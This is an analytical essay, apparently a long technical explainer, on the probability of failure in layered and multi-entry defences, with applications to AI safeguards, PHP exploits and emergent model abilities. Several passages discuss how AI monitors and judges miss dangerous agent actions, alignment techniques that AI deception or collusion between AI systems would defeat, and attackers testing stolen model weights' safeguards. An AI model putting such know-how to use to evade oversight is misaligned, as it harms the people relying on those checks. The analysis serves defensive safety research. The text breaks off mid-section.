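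Kovenock and Roberson illustrate the model with five networks, where losing any one brings down the whole system. Three networks have two entry points each, and two have five layers each. The six entry points contribute 6 to the exposure, and the ten layered targets contribute 0.4. If success is worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker, the defence holds 39% of the time. Removing all ten layered targets would raise this only to 42%, but removing the six entry points would raise it to 96%. A defender with both kinds of target should therefore look at the entry points first.

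### When barriers share a flaw

In the mixed game, the attacker has to spend effort on each layer separately. If one trick works against every layer, the layers protect no better than a single barrier. Layers can share a weakness because they rely on the same supplier, the same password store or, with AI models, similar training data.

Suppose that three barriers each fail 10% of the time. In 5% of cases, a common weakness defeats all three. In the other 95%, each fails independently with probability q. To keep the overall rate at 10%, q must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 5.3%. The defence then fails with probability:

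- Three layers: 0.05 + 0.95 × q³, or 5.0%
- Three entry points: 1 − 0.95 × (1 − q)³, or 19%

If the barriers failed independently, the layered defence would fail 0.1% of the time and the defence with three entry points 27% of the time. The common weakness makes the layered defence fail fifty times as often, but makes the defence with three entry points fail less often. The table shows the results for other sizes of common weakness, with each barrier still failing 10% of the time.

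| Chance that the common weakness defeats all barriers | Three layers: defence fails | Three entry points: defence fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 26% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average number of failed barriers is 0.3 in every row, but correlation makes failures more likely to happen on the same occasion. That is bad for a defender relying on layers, since an attacker gets through only when all of them fail together. With entry points, one failure is enough to lose everything and further failures on the same occasion do no extra harm, so correlation helps the defender by leaving more occasions with no failure. For the same reason, the defender in the auction game does well to put matching amounts on all its targets.

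The advantage for entry points disappears if a second breach does further damage. One flaw that opens a company's public product, internal tools and weight storage at once is probably worse than three flaws that each open one of them on different days. An attacker who learns of a shared weakness will also exploit it deliberately, so the 5% figure will rise.

In a system with many entrances, the attacker's chance of success depends heavily on which barriers share a weakness. If each of the 100 entrances has a 5% chance of a weakness common to its three layers, independent of the other entrances, the attacker gets through somewhere 99% of the time. If all 300 barriers instead share a single weakness with the same 5% chance, the attacker gets through only 6.4% of the time, less than the 9.5% for fully independent barriers. The defender is therefore worst off when the layers at each entrance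 are alike but the entrances differ from one another.

Adding layers doesn't remove a weakness they all share. If that weakness defeats every layer 5% of the time, ten layers fail 5% of the time, just as three do. *SAGE* (2026), a design for AI safeguards, includes a formal version of this limit. Once the shared weakness is larger than the risk a developer can accept, only reducing that weakness can bring the total risk low enough, however much the individual layers improve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends at least as much on what it shares with the others as on its own failure rate.

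Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different programmers wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Later researchers found the same pattern in programs written by AI models. In one experiment with twelve models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

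A common weakness of 5% is also realistic for AI safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent. A judge combined with fixed text-matching rules came close to the independent figure. No attacker was adapting to the checks in that test, so neither result is a worst case. The results still support the advice in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority.

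### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Researchers have also asked how far the methods for making AI systems safe share their weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, compared seven techniques under seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques are:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, and training favours the outputs they prefer.
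- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one learns more than its supervisor knows.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.
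- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

Dung and Mai rated the technique in each of the 49 combinations as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear. They based these ratings on the published literature and their own reasoning, and ran no experiments.

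| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Strong tendency to deceive early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
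| Collusion between AI systems | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

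Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to current training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Human feedback is vulnerable to five of the conditions, and the other two are vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. Adding them to human feedback therefore removes none of its weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both.

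Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with weaknesses that other techniques share. For example, suppose a developer already has one layer that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 20% of the time, but independently, reduces the joint failure rate to 2%. Adding one that fails only 10% of the time, but has a weakness in common with the first that makes both fail 5% of the time, reduces it to 5.3%, assuming the layers otherwise fail independently.

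The table can't supply numbers like these. It counts a technique as vulnerable if a condition gives it any "non-negligible" chance of failing, so it doesn't distinguish a 2% chance from a 90% chance. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. Some of the yes-or-no judgements are also doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the accompanying text it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail in quite different ways.

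Some combinations may also be impossible to build. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas current developers mostly train the abilities first. Researchers would have to show that debate can fit into current training before anyone could rely on it alongside representation engineering.

These techniques also may not count as separate layers, because most of them change the same model. If an attacker makes that model misbehave, there is no second model to stop it, however many techniques went into its training. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares such a model to a doughnut: alignment training may shrink the hole, but the model is still only one layer of defence. The paper also warns against using a model to guard itself. By this standard, Dung and Mai's table mostly describes ways to strengthen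 one layer, though a Scientist AI that checked another system's actions would be a separate one.

### Many layers or one strong barrier

Defence in depth means layering safeguards so that the failure of one doesn't defeat the whole system. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes versions of it in nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

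Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that no single measure is airtight, so AI developers should combine measures whose strengths make up for one another's weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise states that all current techniques for managing AI risk are flawed, but that layering them should provide much stronger protection.

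Hendrycks and colleagues list safety culture, red teaming (hiring people to attack the system to find its flaws), anomaly detection, information security and transparency as layers. Only some of these pass the test for a layer. An attacker has to get past anomaly detection and information security, but not a safety culture. A good culture makes the other measures more reliable, and a bad one can weaken all of them at once, so culture is closer to a shared weakness than to a layer.

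In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2025) accepts much of the case for layers. The first improvements to any barrier are usually the easiest, people are bad at proving that a single barrier is sound, and even a weak layer can delay an attacker or raise an alarm. But an intelligent attacker, unlike an accident, can look for the weakest point of every layer. Delaney argues that a sufficiently capable attacker can defeat any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state with unknown exploits, so one highly secure barrier would be better.

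In the comments, Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children lined up in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers use the Swiss cheese model to argue for a second barrier even when the first is excellent, not to justify weak barriers. Delaney replied that resources are limited, so a defender has to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Zeshen and Delaney can both be right, because adding a good layer to a strong barrier is a different decision from splitting a fixed budget among layers.

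For a fixed budget, whether a single barrier or several layers works better depends on the steepness r of the contest at each barrier. Suppose the defender has 3 units of effort to allocate, and the attacker has 1 unit of skill to use in full at every layer. At r = 1, a single barrier with all 3 units fails 25% of the time, while three independent layers with 1 unit each all fail 12.5% of the time. At r = 10, the figure for the three layers is still 12.5%, but the single barrier fails less than 0.01% of the time. The single barrier is better whenever r is above about 1.8. Leong's tank is a steep case, in which the stronger side nearly always wins and several weak defenses together provide very little protection.

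The result also depends on whether the attacker can reuse its resources at every layer. Skill and knowledge can be reused, but money and computing time are used up. If the attacker has to divide its 1 unit among the three layers, it is outmatched three to one at each, and at r = 1 all three layers fail only 1.6% of the time. Delaney is mainly worried about superhuman AI systems and powerful states. A superhuman system's advantage would be largely skill, so the argument for a single strong barrier is more persuasive against such a system than against an ordinary criminal with a small budget. Delaney would therefore prefer one strong, simple argument that such a system is safe to several weaker ones, but admits that strong arguments are hard to find.

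Delaney's post also warns that extra components make a system harder to understand and give attackers more to exploit, a reason for caution about layers that doesn't depend on steepness. A new layer can therefore add a new entry point. A fourth layer reduces the risk at a three-layer entrance from 0.1% to 0.01%. But if that layer is a monitoring model with access to confidential records or powerful credentials, and an attacker has more than a 0.09% chance of taking it over, adding it makes the defence less safe.

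## Whether a slowly improving attacker causes sudden failure

The arithmetic of entry points and layers took the attacker's strength as fixed. A slowly improving attacker gets a little stronger every year, and the worry is that the defence holds almost to the end and then collapses. People who call such a failure sudden can mean different things:

- Steep: a small gain in the attacker's capability takes the defence from almost certain to hold to almost certain to fail.
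- Unforeseen: nobody can tell beforehand when the defence will fail.
- Too fast to correct: the harm happens before the defender can notice a breach and repair it.

Any of these can occur without the others. A ladder slightly shorter than a wall is useless and a slightly longer one is enough, so the wall fails all at once, but anyone who measures both can predict it. Rust weakens a bridge gradually, and engineers may still have little idea which year it will become unsafe. A thief who copies a model's weights does permanent harm in an afternoon, even if the risk of theft had been rising slowly for a decade.

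Steepness is the easiest to calculate. Its measure is the transition width, which is the increase in the attacker's capability that lowers the defence's chance of holding from 90% to 10%. A smaller width means a steeper fall.

### Many entry points mostly bring failure forward

Suppose there are n entry points of equal strength d, and the attacker has capability a. At each entry point the attacker wins with the logistic probability

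p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where t = k(a − d) is the attacker's lead in units of 1/k. The slope k is the steepness r if capability is the logarithm of effort. Each extra unit multiplies the attacker's odds at an entry point by e, or about 2.7. If the contests are independent, the whole defence holds with probability

H = (1 − p)^n = (1 + e^t)^(−n)

H equals a given value q when the lead is t = ln(q^(−1/n) − 1). The table shows these leads in units of 1/k.

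| Entry points | Lead at which H is 90% | 50% (midpoint) | 10% | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.4 |
| 10 | −4.55 | −2.63 | −1.35 | 3.2 |
| 100 | −6.86 | −4.97 | −3.76 | 3.1 |

With 100 entry points, the midpoint comes 5.0 units earlier than with one, but the width falls only from 4.4 to 3.1. When n is large, the outcome is uncertain only while p is tiny, and there p is close to e^t, so H is close to e^(−n × e^t). Multiplying n by ten in this formula has the same effect as adding 2.3 to t. This shifts the curve to the left without changing its shape, so the width never drops below 3.08.

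It is easier to see what this means in years. Suppose the defender stands still while the attacker's effort doubles every year. The fall from 90% to 10% then takes this long:

| Steepness r | 1 entry point | 10 entry points | 100 entry points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 years | 4.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 7.6 months | 5.5 months | 5.4 months |
| 50 | 46 days | 34 days | 33 days |

Going from one entry point to 100 shortens the fall by about 30% in every row, whereas going from r = 1 to r = 50 shortens it by a factor of 50. The 100 entry points also bring the midpoint forward by 7.2 years at r = 1 and by 8.6 months at r = 10. In both cases, this shift is longer than the fall. A company that forecast its safety from one well-tested entry point and overlooked the other 99 might therefore describe an early failure as sudden. If the defender improves as fast as the attacker, the lead stays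 constant and there is no movement along the curve.

The calculation assumes that all 100 entry points are equally strong. If one is 4.6 units weaker than the rest, it carries about as much risk as the other 99 together. If it is weaker still, the others hardly matter, and the system follows the curve of that single defence, with a width of 4.4. Failure is therefore least abrupt when one defence is far weaker than all the others, which is the clearest weakest-link case.

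### Layers delay failure, and layered entrances sharpen it

With n independent layers, the attacker succeeds with probability p^n. Because the logistic curve is symmetrical, this is a mirror image of the calculation for entry points. The midpoint comes 2.6 units later with ten layers and 5.0 units later with 100, and the widths are again 3.2 and 3.1. Adding independent layers therefore delays failure, which then happens about as gradually as it does with entry points.

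The transition is much steeper in a system with both multiple entrances and multiple layers than in the earlier cases, where the width was about 3. If there are 100 entrances with three independent layers each, an attacker that beats a given layer with probability p gets in somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p³)^100, and the transition width is only 1.25 units. While p is small, a gain that doubles the attacker's chance against one layer multiplies its chance against all three by eight, so the curve for each entrance starts out about three times as steep as the curve for a single barrier. With many entrances, the outcome is decided on this early, steep part. The width falls to 0.76 if each of the 100 entrances has ten layers.

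This is the main exception to the rule that structure affects the date of failure more than its steepness, and many real systems probably resemble it. Three independent layers are still safer than one at every level of attacker capability, so the sharper failure isn't a reason to avoid layers. The sharpening depends on the layers being independent. If the three layers at each entrance share all their weaknesses, they amount to one barrier and the width goes back to 3.1.

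### Votes, relays and the limits on steepness

A majority vote sharpens the transition even more. Suppose 101 monitors vote on whether to stop an action, and each misses it independently with probability p. The defence fails if 51 or more of them miss. It holds 90% of the time when p is about 44% and 10% of the time when p is about 56%. The transition between these points is 0.5 units wide, and its midpoint is the same as for one monitor. At r = 1, an attacker would need 1.7 times the effort to get from one end to the other, compared with 81 times against a single monitor. The transition is this narrow because the share of monitors that miss is rarely more than a few percentage points away from p.

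Engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1950s to make circuits more reliable. In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) showed that enough unreliable relays, which are electrically operated switches, make a reliable circuit when arranged correctly. One of their arrangements, the hammock network, connects relays in a brick-wall pattern and so combines the two structures that make layered entrances steep. *The shape of the reliability polynomial of a hammock network* (2019) gives a brief history of it.

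Such designs work because the curve is steep, so parts slightly better than necessary produce a whole that almost never fails. The same steepness makes the whole fail almost always when its parts are slightly worse than necessary. Lyons warned in 1962 that running everything on a computer in triplicate and taking a majority vote doesn't improve reliability if each copy works less than half the time. Copies that work 90% of the time give a system that works 97% of the time, while copies that work 40% of the time give one that works only 35% of the time.

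Moore and Shannon also proved limits on how flat or steep such a curve can be. The limits hold for independent parts of equal strength, as long as an extra failure never helps the system. Brown, Koç and Kooij (2013), in *Inflection points for network reliability*, state the limit on flatness for communication networks. If each link works with probability p, the network's reliability crosses the curve

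Cp / (1 − p(1 − C))

at most once, for any positive C. The odds on this curve are C times the odds for a single link, so on the capability scale it is the single link's curve moved sideways. A system that crosses each of these copies at most once can't be flatter than a single part anywhere. No arrangement can therefore have a width above 4.4.

Schützenberger's note in *Processing and Transmission of Information*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the limit on steepness. If p is now the probability that a part fails, h(p) the probability that the system fails and h′(p) the slope of that curve, then

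h′(p)² / (h(p)(1 − h(p))) ≤ n / (p(1 − p))

Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), a system of n parts can be at most √n times as steep at its midpoint as one part. Applying the inequality from 10% to 90% shows that the system's transition must be at least about 3.7/√n wide. For 101 parts the minimum is 0.37, so the majority vote's width of 0.5 is not far from the sharpest transition any design could have.

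The same inequality explains why having many entry points steepens the curve so little. A system gets the full factor of √n only if each part has close to even odds of failing when the system does. When a system with 100 entry points has even odds of failing, each entry point has a 0.7% chance, and the inequality allows the system's curve to be at most 1.66 times as steep as a single part's. Schützenberger tightened the inequality by replacing n with the average number of parts that someone must inspect to find out whether the system has failed. An inspector of entry points can stop at the first breach, after 72 checks on average, which lowers the limit to 1.41, close to the true figure of 1.38.

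### Sharp and coarse thresholds

*Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) surveys later mathematical work on the same question for random structures in general. Suppose that each of N parts is "on" with probability p, and take a property that never disappears when another part switches on. The critical probability is the value of p at which the property holds half the time. The threshold is sharp if the range of p over which the property goes from unlikely to likely becomes negligible compared with the critical probability as N grows, and coarse otherwise.

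Perkins's rule of thumb is that thresholds are normally sharp, and are coarse when a few parts, or one small substructure, essentially settle the outcome. In a random network, for example, three links are enough to make a triangle, so containing a triangle has a coarse threshold. Whether the whole network is connected depends on links everywhere, and that threshold is sharp. *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms* (2013) describes a theorem behind the rule, under which any random-graph property that lacks a sharp threshold must be close to a local property.

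A breach is a maximally local property, because it takes only one failed entry point. With n entry points, the critical probability is about 0.69/n, and the window in which the chance of a breach rises from 10% to 90% runs from about 0.11/n to 2.3/n. The window's width and the critical probability both shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the threshold stays coarse as n grows.

The transition is less abrupt in terms of capability than it looks on a graph of p. With 100 entry points, the defence's chance of holding falls from 90% to 10% while the attacker's chance at each one rises from 0.1% to 2.3%. This window always spans about a 22-fold increase in p. At the foot of the logistic curve, every doubling of p takes the same gain in capability, so a 22-fold increase takes a gain of about 3.1, the natural logarithm of 22, which matches the transition width.

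A theorem by Friedgut and Kalai can lead to the same mistake. Rossignol explains in *Arbitrary threshold widths for monotone symmetric properties* that when no part matters more than any other, the window in p is at most of the order of 1/log n. Entry points of equal strength meet this condition, but their threshold is still coarse. Rossignol also finds that if entrances are layered and the number of layers at each one grows with the logarithm of the total number of parts, the threshold is at p = 1/2 and its width is of the order of 1/log n. This threshold is sharp, but it narrows much more slowly than that of a majority vote, whose width is of the order of 1/√n.

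How suddenly a defence fails as the attacker improves depends partly on whether a few breaches can decide the outcome. If one breach is enough, the risk of failure will tend to rise early and gradually, unless the attacker's chance of winning each contest rises steeply. If the outcome depends on how many of a large number of independent parts fail, the defence will hold for longer and then fail quickly.

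### Fixed thresholds that nobody knows

The logistic curve treats every attack as partly a matter of luck. Some defences may involve no luck at all. A check that follows a fixed rule might stop every attacker below some level of capability and no attacker above it, and the defender usually doesn't know where that level is. Suppose there are n such defences whose thresholds are independent draws from the same distribution, and let F(a) be the probability that a threshold lies below a. The system fails when the attacker reaches the lowest threshold, so the chance that it still stands at capability a is

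(1 − F(a))^n

This is the earlier formula with a different meaning. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, every number in the table for entry points still applies. But the system now holds every time until a certain day and fails every time afterwards. The transition width measures how uncertain the defender is about that day, not how steep the failure will be.

A defender can use past breaches to tell the two cases apart. If luck plays a large part, an attacker with a 10% chance of success gets through now and then, so the defender will probably see a few breaches well before the midpoint. With fixed thresholds, the defender gets no such early warnings.

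Adding more defences narrows the uncertainty, but how much depends on the lower tail of the distribution, meaning how often unusually weak defences occur.

| Distribution of thresholds | Width with 1 defence | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Normal with standard deviation 1 | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| Logistic with slope 1 | 4.39 | 3.20 | 3.10 |

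The scales differ between rows, so widths can only be compared within a row. For uniform thresholds, the width is 37 times smaller with 100 defences than with one. These thresholds have a minimum, and the weakest of many defences is almost certain to be just above it. The normal distribution has no minimum, and its width shrinks slowly and is still 0.75 with 10,000 defences. If very weak defences are more common than under the logistic distribution, adding defences can make the date harder to predict. For the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, the width grows from about 6 with one defence to 288 with 100.

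A guaranteed minimum therefore helps forecasting more than a high average does. A developer who tests every entry point against the same demanding attack, and fixes any that fail, creates something like a floor. An entry point that nobody remembered to test, such as the one the contractors' API key opened, returns the system to the heavy-tailed case. Adding defences also does not reduce an uncertainty that they all share. If the tests overrate every defence's threshold by the same unknown amount, the forecast is wrong by that amount however many defences there are.

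### When the stronger side always wins

If the threshold is known and luck plays no part, even a single defence goes from certain to hold to certain to fail when the attacker reaches the threshold. This is the contest with infinite r, and adding entry points can't make the change any steeper. The assumption that the stronger side always wins therefore already implies sudden failure at each defence, and the weakest-link rule only determines which defence fails first.

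Even this assumption doesn't guarantee sudden failure when both sides can choose how to use their resources. Paarporn and Marden's formula for the General Lotto game gives a gradual decline. A defender with 10 units and five targets holds 75% of the time against an attacker with 1 unit, 50% against 2 units and 25% against 4. Each unit the attacker adds lowers the defender's success rate by 25 percentage points up to 2 units, and by less after that.

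The same defender holds 90% of the time against an attacker with 0.4 units and 10% of the time against one with 10 units, which is 25 times the budget. This factor is the same for any number of targets and any defender's budget, because the formula depends only on n times the ratio of the two budgets. Adding targets therefore shifts the curve without changing its width, which is 3.2 on a natural-log scale, practically the same as for ten entry points at r = 1. The curve is smooth because both sides randomise.

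Hard budget limits can make failure sudden again. If the defender puts 2 of its 10 units on each of the five targets, an attacker with a fixed skill of 1.99 never gets in, while one with 2.01 always does. Paarporn and Marden show that in the original Colonel Blotto game, which has hard budgets, the weaker side's payoff changes in steps over part of the range, even though each side's payoff is just the sum of the battlefields it wins.

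A prediction of sudden failure is easier to defend for oversight than for most outside attacks, because an AI system can't save up skill. This assumes that luck plays little part in oversight.

### All-or-nothing scoring

We have assumed so far that the attacker's capability grows smoothly. Researchers have argued for years about whether the capabilities of language models do. Some abilities, called emergent abilities, seemed to be absent from smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. If attacking skills emerged in this way, our assumption would be wrong.

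In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They treated sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties, much like steep and unforeseen failure here. In their explanation, a model gets each token (a word fragment or, here, a digit) right with probability p. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all are right, the model's success rate is roughly p^L. For a five-digit answer, p = 50% gives a success rate of 3%, p = 80% gives 33% and p = 95% gives 77%. Token edit distance, which counts wrong digits instead, improves steadily over the same range.

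They tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance, which smaller tests had not detected. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergence" on purpose in image models by choosing a suitable score.

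Their score for a fully correct answer has the same form as an attacker's chance of passing L layers, and it behaves in the same way. In their illustrative formula, a model with N parameters has a success rate of

exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Raising L has exactly the same effect as raising c. On a logarithmic scale of model size, a longer answer therefore moves the curve to the right without making it any steeper. The rise looks abrupt mainly because of the long stretch before it, where a test with a hundred questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

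Several replies found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice benchmarks throughout training, using accuracy and two continuous scores. All three scores started to improve when the training loss (the model's average prediction error) fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites tasks such as modular arithmetic where the jump remains. It also objects to the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used for part of their BIG-Bench analysis, which divides the total improvement by the size of a typical step. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 on this measure, too low to count as emergent, despite the final jump.

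*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The models' results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score based on the worst digit in each answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

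Schaeffer and colleagues make the stronger case on most of the early examples, but the replies show that their explanation doesn't cover everything. Some of the replies don't establish a sudden jump in ability, though, because a tipping point in the training loss marks where improvement begins, and the improvement after it can be gradual. The clusters are more troubling for a defender. If two almost identical training runs can produce one model with a skill and one without it, nobody can forecast the skill from model size alone, whichever score they use.

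The mirage paper doesn't settle worries about unpredictable abilities in security, because an attacker, unlike an examiner, often can't choose how success is scored. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested in an article that the paper might put such worries to rest. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that a score also has to reflect actual mastery of the task. An intruder with nine correct digits of a ten-digit access code can't get in, and neither can one whose exploit crashes at its last step. In cases like these, p^L is the real chance of success, and giving partial credit changes the graph but not that chance.

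Other attacks are useful to the attacker even when they only partly succeed. A distiller that collects 80% of the intended data has most of what it wanted, and a fraudster who deceives one victim in fifty may still make a profit. Whether partial success is useful also depends on the attacker's own abilities, since a skilled programmer can finish an exploit that a model got nine tenths right but a beginner can't.

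Even when an attack succeeds only if every step does, a defender can measure the steps separately. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model's chance at each step rises over several years from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack goes from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. An evaluator who measured each step could anticipate this rise from the start, though the forecast would be less accurate if steps tended to fail together. An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks, with a hundred attempts a year, would probably have reported zero in the first year and had no reason to expect the later increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any apparent jump against other scores, subsets of the task and prompts, and against the mechanism inside the model.

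## Repeated attempts, detection and repair

An attacker with little chance of success on any one attempt may still get in by trying often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The same formula applies to N equal entry points, because attacking one barrier N times gives the same odds as attacking N barriers once each. With p = 0.1%, the attacker gets in 9.5% of the time after 100 attempts and 63% of the time after 1,000. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the defender would have to cut p to about 0.001%.

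### When attempts fail for the same reason

The formula assumes that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. That is roughly true for a jailbreak that works on some tries and not on others, but false for an exploit that can work only on certain machines.

Suppose 10% of servers have the configuration that an exploit needs, and each attempt on such a server succeeds 1% of the time. The first attempt on a randomly chosen server has a 0.1% chance of success. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts on that server succeeds is only about 10%, because the exploit never works on the other 90% of servers. Each failure makes it less likely that the server has the right configuration. After 100 failures, that probability has fallen from 10% to about 4%, and the next attempt has only about a 0.04% chance of success. This doesn't protect the population as a whole, since an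 attacker who tries 1,000 different servers once each has a 63% chance of breaching at least one.

Attacks on PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, followed a similar pattern in October 2026. Two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. About three weeks after the developers released fixes, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. One likely reason, according to a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), is that modern systems place a program's code at random positions in memory, which most public exploits couldn't reliably get past. A review by the security company Hacktron, *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*,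 adds that the memory layout depends on the version of PHP, its extensions and the website's own software. An exploit built for one target therefore rarely works on another, even if the attacker sends it many times.

Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker. An intruder who has to guess a ten-digit access code all at once faces 10 billion possibilities. If the lock clicks at each correct digit, the intruder needs at most 100 attempts.

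### The race between success and detection

So far a failed attempt has cost the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that with probability d the defender catches the attacker and stops it for good. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Success on attempt k + 1 requires k unnoticed failures first, which have probability (1 − p − d)^k. Adding up the chances over all attempts gives

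p + p(1 − p − d) + p(1 − p − d)² + … = p/(p + d)

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, an attacker with unlimited attempts succeeds 9% of the time, and the race lasts 91 attempts on average. The table compares this with independent attempts and with the exploit that works on only 10% of servers.

| Attempts | Independent, no detection | Exploit suits 10% of servers, no detection | Independent, with d = 1% |
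|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 10% | 9.1% |

The columns are practically identical up to ten attempts, so a short test can't tell a defender which of them applies.

The expression p/(p + d) is the lottery contest from the first section, with p and d in place of the two sides' efforts. Halving p has the same effect as doubling d, so a developer who can't strengthen a safeguard further can get the same benefit by catching attackers more often. Detection also makes failure more gradual. In this example, the attacker's overall chance rises from 10% to 90% as p rises 81-fold, from 0.11% to 9%, which is a transition width of about 4.4 (the natural logarithm of 81). The width is 3.1 for a large, fixed number of independent attempts, as for entry points.

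This assumes that d stays the same while p rises, but a more capable attacker is probably also better at hiding. If d halves each time p doubles, the width falls to about 2.2, which is narrower than any number of equal entry points can make it.

To catch an attacker, a defender has to notice the attempt, trace it to someone and be able to exclude that person. If a defender notices half of all attempts, traces a fifth of those and excludes a tenth of the attackers it traces, it catches the attacker in only 1% of attempts (d = 0.01).

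Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell were hard to detect and block. *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by the web-filtering company Fastly, explains that defenders had no fixed text to search for, because the exploit works by making a request fail at a specific moment. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools that openly used the flaw's nickname, but about a third were labelled as defensive by their senders. The requests came from roughly 3,200 internet addresses, so blocking any one address would have stopped few of them. The first known attempt reached an Amazon decoy server on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that it came through an anonymisation network and that Amazon's researchers couldn't establish how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

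An attacker who can return under a new name isn't really excluded. With m identities, the chance of success is

1 − (d/(p + d))^m

Ten identities raise the attacker's chance of success from 9% to 61%, and 100 make it almost certain. This is a serious problem when distillers have thousands of fake accounts, and it is a good reason to make accounts hard to replace.

Detection doesn't help if the defender can't see the attempts. A thief with a copy of a model's weights can test its safeguards on private computers, and a mathematician can study a published encryption method without anyone knowing. In both cases d is zero, and an attacker with any chance of success on each independent attempt will eventually succeed.

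### Letting the attacker find the weak point

A defender who can't exclude the attacker may still be able to repair the weakness after an attack. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore built a model of this in 2009, the iterated weakest link. In the numerical example in Böhme and Moore (2010), the game goes as follows:

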